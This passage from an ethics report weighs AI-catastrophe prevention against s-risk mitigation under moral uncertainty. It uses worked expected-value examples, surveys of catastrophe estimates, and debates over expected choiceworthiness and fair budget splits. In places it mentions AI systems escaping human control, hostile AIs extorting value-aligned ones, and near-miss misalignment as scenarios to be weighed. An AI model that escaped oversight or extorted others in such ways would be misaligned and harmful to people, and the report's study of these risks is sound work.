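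Besides simulations and worker programs, Gloor worries about futures in which several AI systems compete. Each would have to keep modeling its rivals and react to them under time pressure, and he thinks these demands could plausibly lead to sentience. Conflict and extortion between such systems could cause further suffering. An AI with some concern for suffering might still run simulations, but they would be fewer or less detailed, and it would accept slightly less efficient designs for its worker programs.

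Most of these mechanisms require digital minds that can suffer. Gloor replies that the stakes are high enough for even a 5 percent credence in such minds to matter a great deal. That is true of the expected amount of suffering, but much of prevention's value on the suffering-focused theory still depends on an unsettled question about consciousness.

### Near misses

Alignment research also changes which failures are likely. With no progress at all, an AI that escaped control would probably have goals unrelated to anything people care about. With partial progress, more of the failures would be near misses, with goals close to human values. Gloor gives several reasons why some of these could be worse than a failure with random goals:

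- The AI might faithfully adopt its makers' values when those values are cruel or careless. For example, its makers might give everyone, including a few sadists, vast resources to use as they please.
- People might fix a definition of suffering too early and leave out some minds that can suffer. An AI with random goals would ignore those minds too, but it would have less reason to create them, since humans value sentient life and may want more of it.
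- An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible might misunderstand happiness and fill the future with minds that suffer at least some of the time.
- An AI that shares human values gives hostile AI systems something to threaten. They could offer to refrain from causing suffering if it surrendered its resources.

Gloor thinks most flawed attempts would lead to about as much suffering as random goals. The concern is that the rare exceptions can have a large effect on the total. Suppose prevention still lowers the chance of an ordinary suffering catastrophe by 0.05 points, but also creates a 0.01-point chance, one in ten thousand, of a near miss with 1,000 units of suffering. The near miss adds 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.10 units of expected suffering, twice the benefit of 0.05. Prevention's suffering-focused value falls to −0.05, while its symmetric value is still 0.94.

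Some kinds of alignment work carry less of this risk. Gloor favors AI systems that let people correct them, because this gives people more time to notice mistakes. He also suggests starting with a limited AI that stabilizes the world without trying to represent human values in full. Overall, he judges alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views when researchers pay little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive when they take care to avoid them. This suggests that a funder with some credence in suffering-focused ethics should look closely at which prevention projects to support, as well as how much to spend on them.

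### When prevention becomes harmful on one theory

Two further changes to the inputs show that the suffering-focused value of prevention can easily fall to zero or below. The first raises the amount of suffering in the good future from 1 unit to 6. In the second, prevention raises the chance of a suffering catastrophe by 0.05 points instead of lowering it, so the chance of an empty catastrophe falls by 1.05 points.

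| Assumptions | Prevention, symmetric | Prevention, suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| Good future contains 6 units of suffering | 0.99 | 0 |
| Prevention raises the chance of a suffering catastrophe | 0.94 | −0.05 |
| Both changes | 0.89 | −0.10 |

If the good future contains 6 units of suffering, it is worth 100/100 − 6 = −5 on the suffering-focused theory, the same as an average AI catastrophe. Preventing the catastrophe then achieves nothing on this theory, and with any more suffering than that, prevention does harm.

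Many people would still consider a future with six units of suffering for every 100 of happiness very good. Gloor would probably find even that ratio optimistic. He estimated that a future with nearly as much happiness as possible is about 40 times less likely than the many futures in which civilization spreads through space with far less happiness. The other change is also small, since it replaces a one-in-2,000 fall in the chance of a suffering catastrophe with an equal rise. A funder has no existing method for determining whether a research program would cause the fall or the rise.

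The funder therefore cannot be confident that prevention is good on the suffering-focused theory. But its value stays close to zero in all these cases, and the symmetric theory strongly favors it throughout. Mitigation keeps its value of 0.20 on both theories, because neither change affects it. (If the theories oppose each other's projects, bargaining between them also becomes harder.)

Neither project in the example addresses the suffering that occurs within the good future. At baseline, that future accounts for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units of expected suffering and the suffering catastrophe for 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit, so almost half of the total comes from a world where people kept control of AI. Work on the moral status and treatment of digital minds might reduce that part, but such work falls outside mitigation as defined here.

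### The dispute over reducing extinction risk

Writers on the long-term future have debated the same change of sign for extinction risks in general. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) conclude that efforts to prevent human extinction do more good than harm in expectation. According to DiGiovanni's detailed critique, they argue that future people will probably have values that present people would endorse on reflection, and the technology to act on them. They also argue that even if human expansion into space causes suffering, other beings might colonize space instead and do worse, and humans might rescue beings who are already suffering elsewhere. They add that efforts to prevent extinction also tend to prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage cooperation.

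DiGiovanni doubts that future people will be as benevolent as this requires. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would keep human-caused suffering from growing would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. Artificial minds may be even harder for people to empathize with than farm animals. Future people may also hold whichever values spread most easily, whether or not those values are kind.

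Another of DiGiovanni's arguments is for people who think a valuable life needs many ingredients, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom as well as pleasure. On this view, a future that lacks one of them may contain little value. Suffering is bad without any such combination, so a future that goes partly wrong could have most of the possible suffering and little of the possible good. This argument does not depend on giving suffering extra weight, but it does not apply for someone who thinks only happiness is valuable.

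DiGiovanni gives a condition for comparing human colonization of space with colonization by other beings. Suppose human colonization would be bad, and colonization by others would be *x* times as bad. Let *p* be the probability that others would colonize space if humans died out. Human survival is then the lesser evil only if *p* × *x* is greater than 1. If *p* is 10 percent, colonization by others would have to be more than ten times as bad as colonization by humans. DiGiovanni acknowledges that nobody knows either number.

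The estimate for rescues is just as sensitive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on aims opposed to them. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10, because many well-meaning people would still create more life, and more suffering with it. This change alone is enough to reverse the result on a suffering-focused view.

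The critique shows that someone with a strongly suffering-focused view can't be sure whether human survival is good or bad. It does not show that survival is bad, and DiGiovanni argues firmly against trying to make extinction more likely. The critique also does little to weaken the case for survival for people who hold the symmetric view and don't think value is complex.

Neither side's conclusion transfers directly to AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz limit their strongest statement to extinction from causes other than AI. For AI, the comparison is between a civilization run by humans and one run by machines that have displaced them. DiGiovanni suggests, very tentatively, that the machines would cause slightly less suffering. The example assumes the opposite, with 5 units of suffering in an average catastrophe and 1 in the good future. If DiGiovanni is right, preventing catastrophe is worth roughly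 nothing on the suffering-focused theory.

### Catastrophes that stop short of extinction

Rozendal considers what happens when a catastrophe does not kill everyone. A nuclear war, for example, could cause extinction, a collapse from which civilization later recovers, or global disruption without a collapse. Disruption could reverse social progress, help authoritarian governments take power and make dangerous technology harder to regulate. Rozendal thinks these effects would make the long-term future worse on a wide range of moral views.

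The value of preventing nuclear war then depends on how likely each result is. If disruption is ten or a hundred times as likely as extinction, preventing the war mostly prevents disruption, and someone with a suffering-focused view can support it even if they consider extinction the lesser evil. If the three results are about equally likely, the same person may oppose it. Rozendal does not settle which is true. Gloor estimated that 80 to 90 percent of large biological or nuclear catastrophes would only delay the colonization of space, but Rozendal objects that Gloor overlooked disruption.

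AI is an exception in Rozendal's analysis too. A hostile AI could search for the last survivors, so an AI catastrophe is less likely to stop short of extinction. AI could also lead to futures much worse than extinction or much better than the present. Rozendal concludes that aligning advanced AI is important on practically every ethical theory. Given the near-miss calculation, this claim is too strong if it covers all alignment work, but it is plausible for work that also guards against the worst failures.

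A common reply to moral uncertainty is that humanity should survive first and settle its ethics later, since it could still choose extinction later but could never reverse it. Rozendal argues that this option is worth little. Future people could use it only if they were able to change course and wanted to do so for moral reasons, and a civilization like that would probably have a good future anyway. In the worst futures, nobody with power would want to stop. Gloor makes the same argument but still gives the option some weight, because later generations will know more than people do now.

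### Limiting prevention to projects that do not raise s-risks

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, approaches the trade-off through the ethics of imposing risks on other people, without adding up happiness and suffering. Getting an injured person to a hospital can justify driving fast and putting pedestrians in slightly more danger, but making someone's pleasure more intense cannot justify the same danger. Knutsson thinks risks are especially hard to justify when the people exposed have not consented and someone else benefits.

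Knutsson argues that risking vast suffering for the sake of a flourishing future has all these features. If the future goes badly, the people who suffer will probably not be those who would have lived happily had it gone well. They would bear all the harm from a risk taken to benefit people who never came to exist. He concludes that people should generally limit extinction prevention to measures that also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least do not increase it. His examples include preventing the most dangerous conflicts and building AI safety mechanisms that also guard against s-risks.

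Prevention in the original example seems to pass this test. Raising the chance of a good future by one percentage point adds 0.01 units of expected suffering, and lowering the chance of a suffering catastrophe removes 0.05. If prevention instead raises the chance of a suffering catastrophe, it fails the test even though its value under the symmetric theory is 0.94.

A supporter of the symmetric view can object that the test ignores what the people who would have flourished stand to lose. Knutsson doubts that their absence would be bad at all, so whether the objection succeeds depends on the original moral disagreement. A strict version of the test could also rule out much ordinary life-saving, because a project that helps civilization survive nearly always adds some chance of later suffering. The test is more useful for choosing between prevention projects. When two would reduce the chance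 of catastrophe by similar amounts, the funder can pick the one less likely to lead to a near miss.

### Published estimates of AI catastrophe

The example puts the baseline chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. Published estimates range from almost nothing to well over half.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to this report's definition of an AI catastrophe. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

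Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because the models were probably trained on many of the same texts, including reports of the earlier survey. Their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters 18 percent of the time.

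Other groups have given much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent before the event began. The question differed slightly from the one in the survey, and people who attend an event about AI risk may be more worried than most.

Individual experts disagree just as widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as predicting a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two higher estimates, both for human extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about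 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

A lower chance of catastrophe is a reason to spend less on AI safety as a whole, but it does not by itself favor either prevention or mitigation. Suppose the chance is 5 percent instead of 20, one in 20 catastrophes still involves vast suffering, and each project still removes the same fraction of its target. Prevention is then worth 0.26 on the symmetric theory and 0.0125 on the suffering-focused one, and mitigation is worth 0.05 on both. Every value is a quarter of what it was, so the ranking under each theory stays the same.

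### Published estimates of s-risks

The share of AI catastrophes that would involve vast suffering affects the comparison more, and there is much less evidence about it. Gloor told a reader that nobody had assigned probabilities in a principled way to the s-risk scenarios he described. He thought extremely good outcomes were much more likely than extremely bad ones, because future people would aim for the good ones and the worst outcomes require things to go wrong in very specific ways.

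AI experts rarely discuss the question. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online collection of quotations from the website If Anyone Builds It, includes a 2011 remark by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. He said the chance of a very bad outcome within a year of human-level AI might be 5 percent or 50 percent, but thought prolonged suffering was "quite unlikely". This is one person's offhand opinion from long before current AI systems existed. The guesses by the Foundational Research Institute and 80,000 Hours described earlier compare s-risks with extinction but give no probability for either.

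The closest recent survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), asked 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025 for forecasts about digital minds. The median participant thought it 90 percent likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 65 percent likely that someone will create them by 2100. The median forecast was that if the first one is an AI system created by 2040, digital minds could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years.

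Participants disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, though they leaned slightly toward positive. The optimists expected designers to make digital minds happy, or the minds to modify themselves. The pessimists expected neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

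The survey makes vast digital suffering harder to dismiss, but it does not provide the missing probability. Overall welfare could be positive even if billions of minds suffered, as in the good future with 6 units of suffering. Caviola and Saad also did not ask how much suffering to expect if AI escaped human control.

Without a good estimate, the funder can try several values. The table keeps the total chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and assumes each project removes the same fraction of its target as in the original example.

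| Share of AI catastrophes with vast suffering | Prevention, symmetric | Prevention, suffering-focused | Mitigation, either theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 20 (original example) | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 in 3 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The symmetric theory favors prevention unless at least about a third of AI catastrophes would involve vast suffering. The suffering-focused theory favors mitigation in every row, but the rows differ most in how much the choice matters on this theory. Mitigation's advantage over prevention is 0.15 in the original example but only 0.015 if 1 in 200 catastrophes would involve vast suffering. The smaller advantage will have much less influence on the budget of a funder who averages the theories.

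## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

A funder who finds the symmetric theory 70 percent likely could act as if it were true instead of averaging across theories. In the worked example, the funder would then spend the whole budget on prevention. Some philosophers have defended this approach, but its problems are much of the reason averaging is appealing.

### Following one favorite theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule of choosing an option that one's most credible moral theory permits. Many people already seem to follow it, since they call themselves utilitarians or Kantians and try to act accordingly, though few would claim to be certain. Gustafsson and Torpman (*In defence of my favourite theory*, 2014) argue that the rule produces consistent choices over time and never requires comparing value across theories. They think each of its main rivals lacks one or the other of these advantages.

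One alternative to maximizing expected choiceworthiness is to choose the option most likely to be right. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of Ursula, who divides her credence almost equally among three theories that rank her four options differently.

| Theory | Her credence | Options from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
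| Theory 1 | 33% | A, A′, C, B |
| Theory 2 | 33% | C, B, A, A′ |
| Theory 3 | 34% | B, A, A′, C |

Ursula starts with A. Two of the three theories rank B above A, so she switches to B. Two rank C above B, so she switches to C, and two rank A′ above C, so she ends up with A′. But all three theories rank A′ below A. Under My Favourite Theory, she would have followed the third theory throughout, switching to B and then stopping.

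The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose a risky option is worth 5 on the theory someone finds slightly more credible and 1 on the other, while a safe option is worth 4 on both. The rule favors the risky option, even though it gains only 1 unit over the safe one if the first theory is correct and loses 3 if the second is. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this objection assumes a unit is the same size on both theories, which a defender of the rule can deny. The rule is harder to defend in Susan's choice between Anne and the chimpanzee. Splitting the medicine is not the best option on either of her theories, so the rule never allows it, although it is a close second on each theory's own scale.

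The earlier objection about dividing a theory into variants also applies to this rule. If the symmetric theory were split into three equally credible versions, each would have about 23 percent of the credence. The suffering-focused theory, with 30 percent, would then become the favorite, and the whole budget would move to mitigation. Gustafsson and Torpman suggest treating two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories differ.

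MacAskill and Ord reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions agree about the choice in front of her, but they count as separate theories because they would disagree in a few rare cases. Utilitarianism therefore has more of her credence than any other single theory, so under the rule she must follow it, even though she is almost sure it is false. Gustafsson answers that if the 98 versions obviously belong together, there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and the rule could use that. But until someone specifies that grouping, the rule cannot guide a funder whose main theory has many variants.

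Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory for a different reason. Suppose a person finds two theories equally likely and is about to read a paper that will raise their credence in one of them to 60 percent. They will then choose between the risky option and the safe one. The risky option will be worth 5 on whichever theory the paper supports and 1 on the other. Under the rule, they will take the risky option whichever theory the paper supports.

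If the first theory is correct, there is a 60 percent chance that the paper will support it. The plan of taking the risk is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, while always playing safe is worth 4. The sums are the same for the second theory, so the plan is worse on both, and showing this doesn't require comparing units across theories. Gustafsson shows that several other rules that avoid such comparisons have the same defect. Averaging avoids this defect as long as the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed, so he concludes that averaging might still be the best approach even if the exchange rate is arbitrary.

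### The formula and what it requires

MEC gives each option a score, which is its average choiceworthiness across theories, as in Susan's case. For an option *A*, the formula is:

Expected choiceworthiness of *A* = *p*₁*V*₁(*A*) + *p*₂*V*₂(*A*) + … + *p*ₙ*V*ₙ(*A*)

Here *p*₁ is the credence in the first theory and *V*₁(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of *A* according to it.

The formula requires each theory to show how much better one option is than another, and not only which is better, just as a thermometer shows how much hotter one day is than another. MacAskill and colleagues call this an interval scale. Many moral theories do not obviously have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of Kantianism, which sorts acts by whether they satisfy a moral law and does not imply that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

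The theories also need a common unit, because multiplying every value on the symmetric theory by 50 would give that theory far more influence and could change the ranking. They do not need a common zero, because adding 50 to every symmetric value would raise every option's score by 0.7 × 50 = 35 and leave the ranking unchanged.

Some pairs of theories seem to share a unit. MacAskill and Ord compare utilitarianism with a variant that counts everyone's well-being except Richard Nixon's. The two theories agree about everybody else, so it is natural to say that a unit of another person's well-being is worth the same on both. Where no such comparison is possible, MacAskill and Ord don't recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

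In the worked example, the differences between the numbers each theory assigns are meaningful. A scale factor of 1, assumed for now, puts both theories' numbers in the same unit. Other scale factors can change the answer.

### The analogy with empirical risk

MacAskill and Ord's main argument for MEC is that people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat uncertainty about anything else. The standard rule for empirical uncertainty is to maximize expected value, whatever the subject, and they argue that it would be arbitrary to switch rules only for moral claims. If the right way to handle empirical risk turns out to be more cautious than taking a plain average, they would apply the same caution to moral risk.

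We can assign a probability to a moral theory even though the theory, unlike the result of a coin toss, is either necessarily true or necessarily false. We can do the same with mathematical claims. A person who has not worked out the thousandth digit of pi should still be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is a 7.

MacAskill and Ord also describe Sophie, who is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person but does not know whether a chicken is one. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If she had to follow different rules for the two kinds of doubt, she might have to spend a lot of effort working out which kind she had before deciding what to eat. A funder who is unsure whether a digital mind's distress counts as suffering could easily have the same problem.

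In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) doubt the analogy, though they don't think their doubts refute MEC. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but it is controversial whether rival moral theories share any scale. The worry is serious, and MacAskill and Ord allow for it by restricting MEC to theories that can be compared.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also think that a rule for moral uncertainty should select good compromises between theories, whereas expected value theory selects good gambles. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because MEC often selects a compromise when one is available, as it does for Susan. They still object that MEC rarely supports giving each theory a share of the money equal to one's credence in it, but this is a fault only if there is good reason to split the money.

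### Small credences in extreme theories

Averaging can let a theory given very little credence determine the result if the values it assigns are large enough. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) explains that MEC inherits this problem, known as fanaticism, from expected value theory. In MacAskill and Ord's example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 percent sure that he should, but has 1 percent credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If "absolutely wrong" means a value of minus infinity, the average for lying is also minus infinity, so MEC requires Doug to let the ten people die.

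The funder would face the same problem with a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering. If a unit of happiness had its ordinary value on that view and a unit of suffering were infinitely bad, a funder with only 1 percent credence in the view would have to spend the whole budget on mitigation.

MacAskill and Ord don't think Doug can avoid the problem by giving the extreme theory no credence, because he could imagine evidence that would support it. They add that he should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten people is infinitely wrong, and with infinities on both sides, the average is undefined. But uncertainty about ordinary facts raises the same problem. For example, there may be a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. MacAskill and Ord therefore don't see the problem as a reason to treat moral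 uncertainty differently, though this doesn't solve it.

MacAskill and Ord also offer a partial remedy, which is to match the theories at a different point. Doug could assume that a lie is equally bad on both theories, which makes saving a life worth an infinitesimal amount on the absolutist one. They find this comparison less natural, though they give it some credence. For the funder, it would mean holding the badness of suffering fixed across the views and treating happiness as a tie-breaker on the lexical view. Prevention would then be worth 0.04 on the lexical view and mitigation 0.20, the same as if happiness had no weight. Giving that view 1 percent credence would hardly change the averages.

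### The worked example with constant returns

Constant returns mean that twice as much money achieves twice as much. With 70 percent credence in the symmetric theory and 30 percent in the suffering-focused one, the scores for spending the whole budget on one kind of work are:

- Prevention: 0.7 × 1.04 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.728 + 0.015 = 0.743.
- Mitigation: 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.20.

If *q* is the credence in the suffering-focused theory, prevention scores 1.04 − 0.99*q*, and mitigation scores 0.20 whatever *q* is. Prevention therefore scores higher until *q* passes about 85 percent. The threshold is well above 50 percent because the choice matters more on the symmetric theory, where prevention is better by 0.84, than on the suffering-focused one, where mitigation is better by 0.15.

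The funder could also divide the money. If a share *x* goes to prevention and the rest to mitigation, the score is

0.743*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*) = 0.20 + 0.543*x*.

This is a straight line, so every percentage point moved from mitigation to prevention adds the same 0.00543, and the best share for prevention is 100 percent. A 70–30 split would score only 0.58, more than a fifth below the maximum. Other inputs would change the slope, but no mixed split could be the single best choice. With a downward slope, everything would go to mitigation, and with a flat line, every split would be equally good.

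When a credence moves from 84 to 86 percent, the whole budget switches sides. This is less absurd than it may seem, because choosing the wrong side near the switching point loses little. At 86 percent, prevention scores about 0.19 and mitigation 0.20, so choosing prevention loses only about 0.01. At 30 percent, choosing the wrong side would lose 0.543.

MEC can still favor a compromise if a single project offers one. Suppose hybrid work scored 1.00 on the symmetric theory and 0.16 on the suffering-focused theory. It would rank second on both, behind prevention on the first and mitigation on the second. Its weighted average would be 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.748, just ahead of prevention. The funder would then spend everything on hybrid work, for much the same reason that Susan splits the medicine.

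### Diminishing returns

A funder usually pays for the best projects first, so later money achieves less. In a simple model of this, the effect of spending on each cause grows with the square root of its share of the budget. A quarter of the budget then achieves half as much as the whole budget would, and 1 percent achieves a tenth as much.

Let *a* be the credence-weighted value of spending everything on prevention (0.743) and *b* the same for mitigation (0.20). The score is now

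*a*√*x* + *b*√(1 − *x*).

At the best split, moving a little more money in either direction gains nothing, so the last dollar in each pot does equal good. Setting the two marginal effects equal gives

*a* / (2√*x*) = *b* / (2√(1 − *x*)).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives (1 − *x*)/*x* = *b*²/*a*², and therefore

*x* = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²) = 0.552 / (0.552 + 0.040) ≈ 0.93.

The funder should spend about 93 percent on prevention and 7 percent on mitigation. This split scores about 0.77, compared with 0.743 for prevention alone. A 70–30 split scores about 0.73, only 5 percent below the best.

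The table shows the share for prevention at different credences.

| Credence in suffering-focused theory | My Favourite Theory, constant returns | MEC, constant returns | MEC, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 83% |
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 61% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

In the first row, the funder is certain of the symmetric theory and still gives 4 percent to mitigation, because even on that theory the first mitigation projects do more good than the last prevention projects. With constant returns, even a funder who is deeply unsure about ethics gives the whole budget to one side. Under MEC, then, the reason to split the budget is diminishing returns, and moral doubt changes the size of the shares but does not produce a split by itself.

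The square-root assumption guarantees some money for both pots because the first dollar in each is enormously effective. If returns diminish more gently, one pot might get nothing. Suppose the marginal effect in each pot falls steadily from four-thirds of the average for the first dollar to two-thirds for the last. If a whole budget were spent at the rate of prevention's last dollar, it would achieve 0.743 × 2/3 ≈ 0.50, compared with 0.20 × 4/3 ≈ 0.27 at the rate of mitigation's first dollar, so the funder should again spend everything on prevention.

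Returns fall faster when the budget is large relative to the field. Someone donating a few thousand dollars will hardly change which projects remain unfunded, so their returns are roughly constant and they maximize expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to one side. A foundation that could double the small s-risk field would probably run short of good projects to fund, so it has a much stronger reason to divide its money.

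### Is it a mistake to want to split?

Many people want to divide their money between causes whatever the returns are. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favors a deworming program and one that favors local soup kitchens. They think she should give each cause a share equal to her credence in the theory that favors it.

To show what MEC implies, they suppose that she has 60 percent credence in the first theory and that, on each theory, a dollar to its own cause is worth five times as much as a dollar to the other. If she gives *d* percent to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8*d*. This increases with *d*, so under MEC she should give everything to deworming. They take this as a reason to look for another rule.

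In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss a similar case, "splitting the pot". James has a fixed sum for charity and knows exactly what it would achieve against poverty or for animal welfare, but not how to weigh one against the other. They report that many people in his position feel strongly inclined to divide the money. MEC supports this only if returns diminish, whereas the Nash solution, a bargaining rule, can support it even with constant returns.

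But the Nash solution is then indifferent between dividing the money and tossing a weighted coin for all of it. In the worked example, a 70–30 split is worth 0.788 on the symmetric theory and 0.095 on the suffering-focused one. A coin with a 70 percent chance of sending everything to prevention, and otherwise sending everything to mitigation, has the same expected value as the split on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin. They conclude that either returns in such cases are not constant, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one side.

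They consider the defense that if many donors each tossed the coin, the total would come out close to a 70–30 split anyway. They reply that this uses a rule for moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem between donors, which people should handle separately.

The coin example seems to count more against the wish to split than against MEC. The coin and the split are equally good under both theories, so anyone who strongly prefers the split must care about something outside both theories. They may suspect that returns diminish, in which case MEC also favors the split. They may also think that each theory is entitled to its share. Kaczmarek and colleagues build their own rule around such entitlements, but the funder can't treat a moral theory unfairly, because it isn't a person.

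The argument is much weaker for someone who rejects the common scale, because the 0.743 that favors prevention then has no clear meaning. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 draft tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of MEC, but the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which of the two is better.

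## Putting symmetric and suffering-focused theories on one scale

The MEC scores so far use a scale factor of 1, which makes a unit of suffering equally bad on both theories. The funder could just as easily assume that a unit of happiness is equally good on both. Each theory would still rank every outcome as before, but the MEC recommendation in the worked example would reverse.

### Two readings of the suffering-focused theory

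If the suffering-focused theory is *H*/100 − *S*, suffering counts as much as usual, happiness counts a hundredth as much as usual, and the scale factor is 1. If it is *H* − 100*S*, happiness counts as much as usual, suffering counts 100 times as much as usual, and the scale factor is 100.

| Whole budget spent on | Symmetric | Suffering-focused, factor 1 | Suffering-focused, factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
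| Prevention | 1.04 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Mitigation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20 |

Prevention is better by 0.84 on the symmetric theory. Mitigation is better by 0.15*s* on the suffering-focused theory, where *s* is the scale factor. If *q* is the credence in the suffering-focused theory, the two projects tie when (1 − *q*) × 0.84 = *q* × 0.15*s*, which gives

*q* = 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.15*s*).

With constant returns and a factor of 1, this gives the earlier threshold of about 85 percent. With a factor of 100, prevention is the better choice only if *q* is below about 5.3 percent. The last column of the table uses the square-root model of diminishing returns from the previous section.

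| Scale factor | Credence at which the projects tie | Prevention's share at 30% credence, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 93% |
| 3 | 65% | 85% |
| 10 | 36% | 58% |
| 30 | 16% | 27% |
| 100 | 5.3% | 12% |

At 30 percent credence and constant returns, the whole budget switches to mitigation once the factor passes about 13.

If the funder adds the two formulas together, weighted by credence, the result is a single theory, (0.7 + 0.003*s*)*H* − (0.7 + 0.3*s*)*S*. The funder then acts as if suffering counted about 1.4 times as much as happiness with a factor of 1, and about 31 times as much with a factor of 100. As an earlier table showed, the projects tie at a weight of 6.25, which lies between these two weights, so the two factors favor different projects.

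Factors outside the range from 1 to 100 are hard to justify for this pair of theories. Compared with the symmetric theory, a factor of 1,000 would make happiness ten times as valuable on the suffering-focused theory, and a factor below 1 would make suffering less bad. Neither fits the reasons people give for focusing on suffering. But the range is still wide enough to support almost any budget.

### The two-envelopes problem

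The two-envelope problem raises the same difficulty. One of two sealed envelopes contains twice as much money as the other, and Ann picks one at random. She calls the amount in her envelope one unit. The other envelope is equally likely to contain two units or half a unit, which averages 1.25 units, so it seems she should swap. But after swapping, she could reason the same way and swap back.

Ann mistakenly treats the amount in her envelope as a fixed unit, when it is a larger sum in one case than in the other. Counting in dollars removes the puzzle. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, she is equally likely to gain or lose $10 by swapping.

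The funder can make the same mistake with the two projects. Prevention is worth 5.2 times as much as mitigation on the symmetric theory and a quarter as much on the suffering-focused theory. If the funder uses mitigation as the unit, prevention is worth 0.7 × 5.2 + 0.3 × 0.25 ≈ 3.7 on average and looks better. Mitigation looks better if the unit is prevention, because it is then worth 0.7 × 0.19 + 0.3 × 4 ≈ 1.3 on average.

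To put the two theories on one scale, the funder needs a common unit, a quantity that matters equally whichever theory is correct. Philosophers disagree about whether one exists.

### A shared anchor

The simplest proposal is to find something on which the theories agree and give it the same value on each. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, consider someone unsure whether everyone's well-being counts or only that of people alive now. Improving an existing person's life is valuable on both views, so it is natural to give that improvement the same value on both. The two views then differ only in whether benefits to future people add value.

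This works well when theories disagree about who counts. The funder's theories agree about who counts but disagree about how to weigh happiness against suffering, so either could serve as the anchor.

There is some reason to use suffering as the anchor. As the weight on suffering grows, the weak theory approaches the absolute view. With suffering as the anchor, the approach is smooth, and the tipping point moves only from about 85 percent at a weight of 100 to about 84 percent at a weight of 1,000. With happiness as the anchor, the tipping point falls from 5.3 percent to about 0.5 percent over the same range and keeps falling toward zero. The absolute view itself can't be anchored to happiness, because it gives happiness no value. A funder who takes the whole family of suffering-focused views seriously will therefore find suffering the more convenient anchor, though this doesn't show that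 it is the correct one.

Two theories can agree about ratios of value without this fixing a common scale between them. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. In their example, Annie and Betty would each live nine more years if given a drug. On both theories, saving both women is twice as good as saving one, but using the value of saving one as the shared unit produces incompatible scales for women of different ages. On prioritarianism, nine more years are worth less to someone who has lived 64 years than to someone who has lived 16, so the exchange rate between the theories nearly doubles when the women are older.

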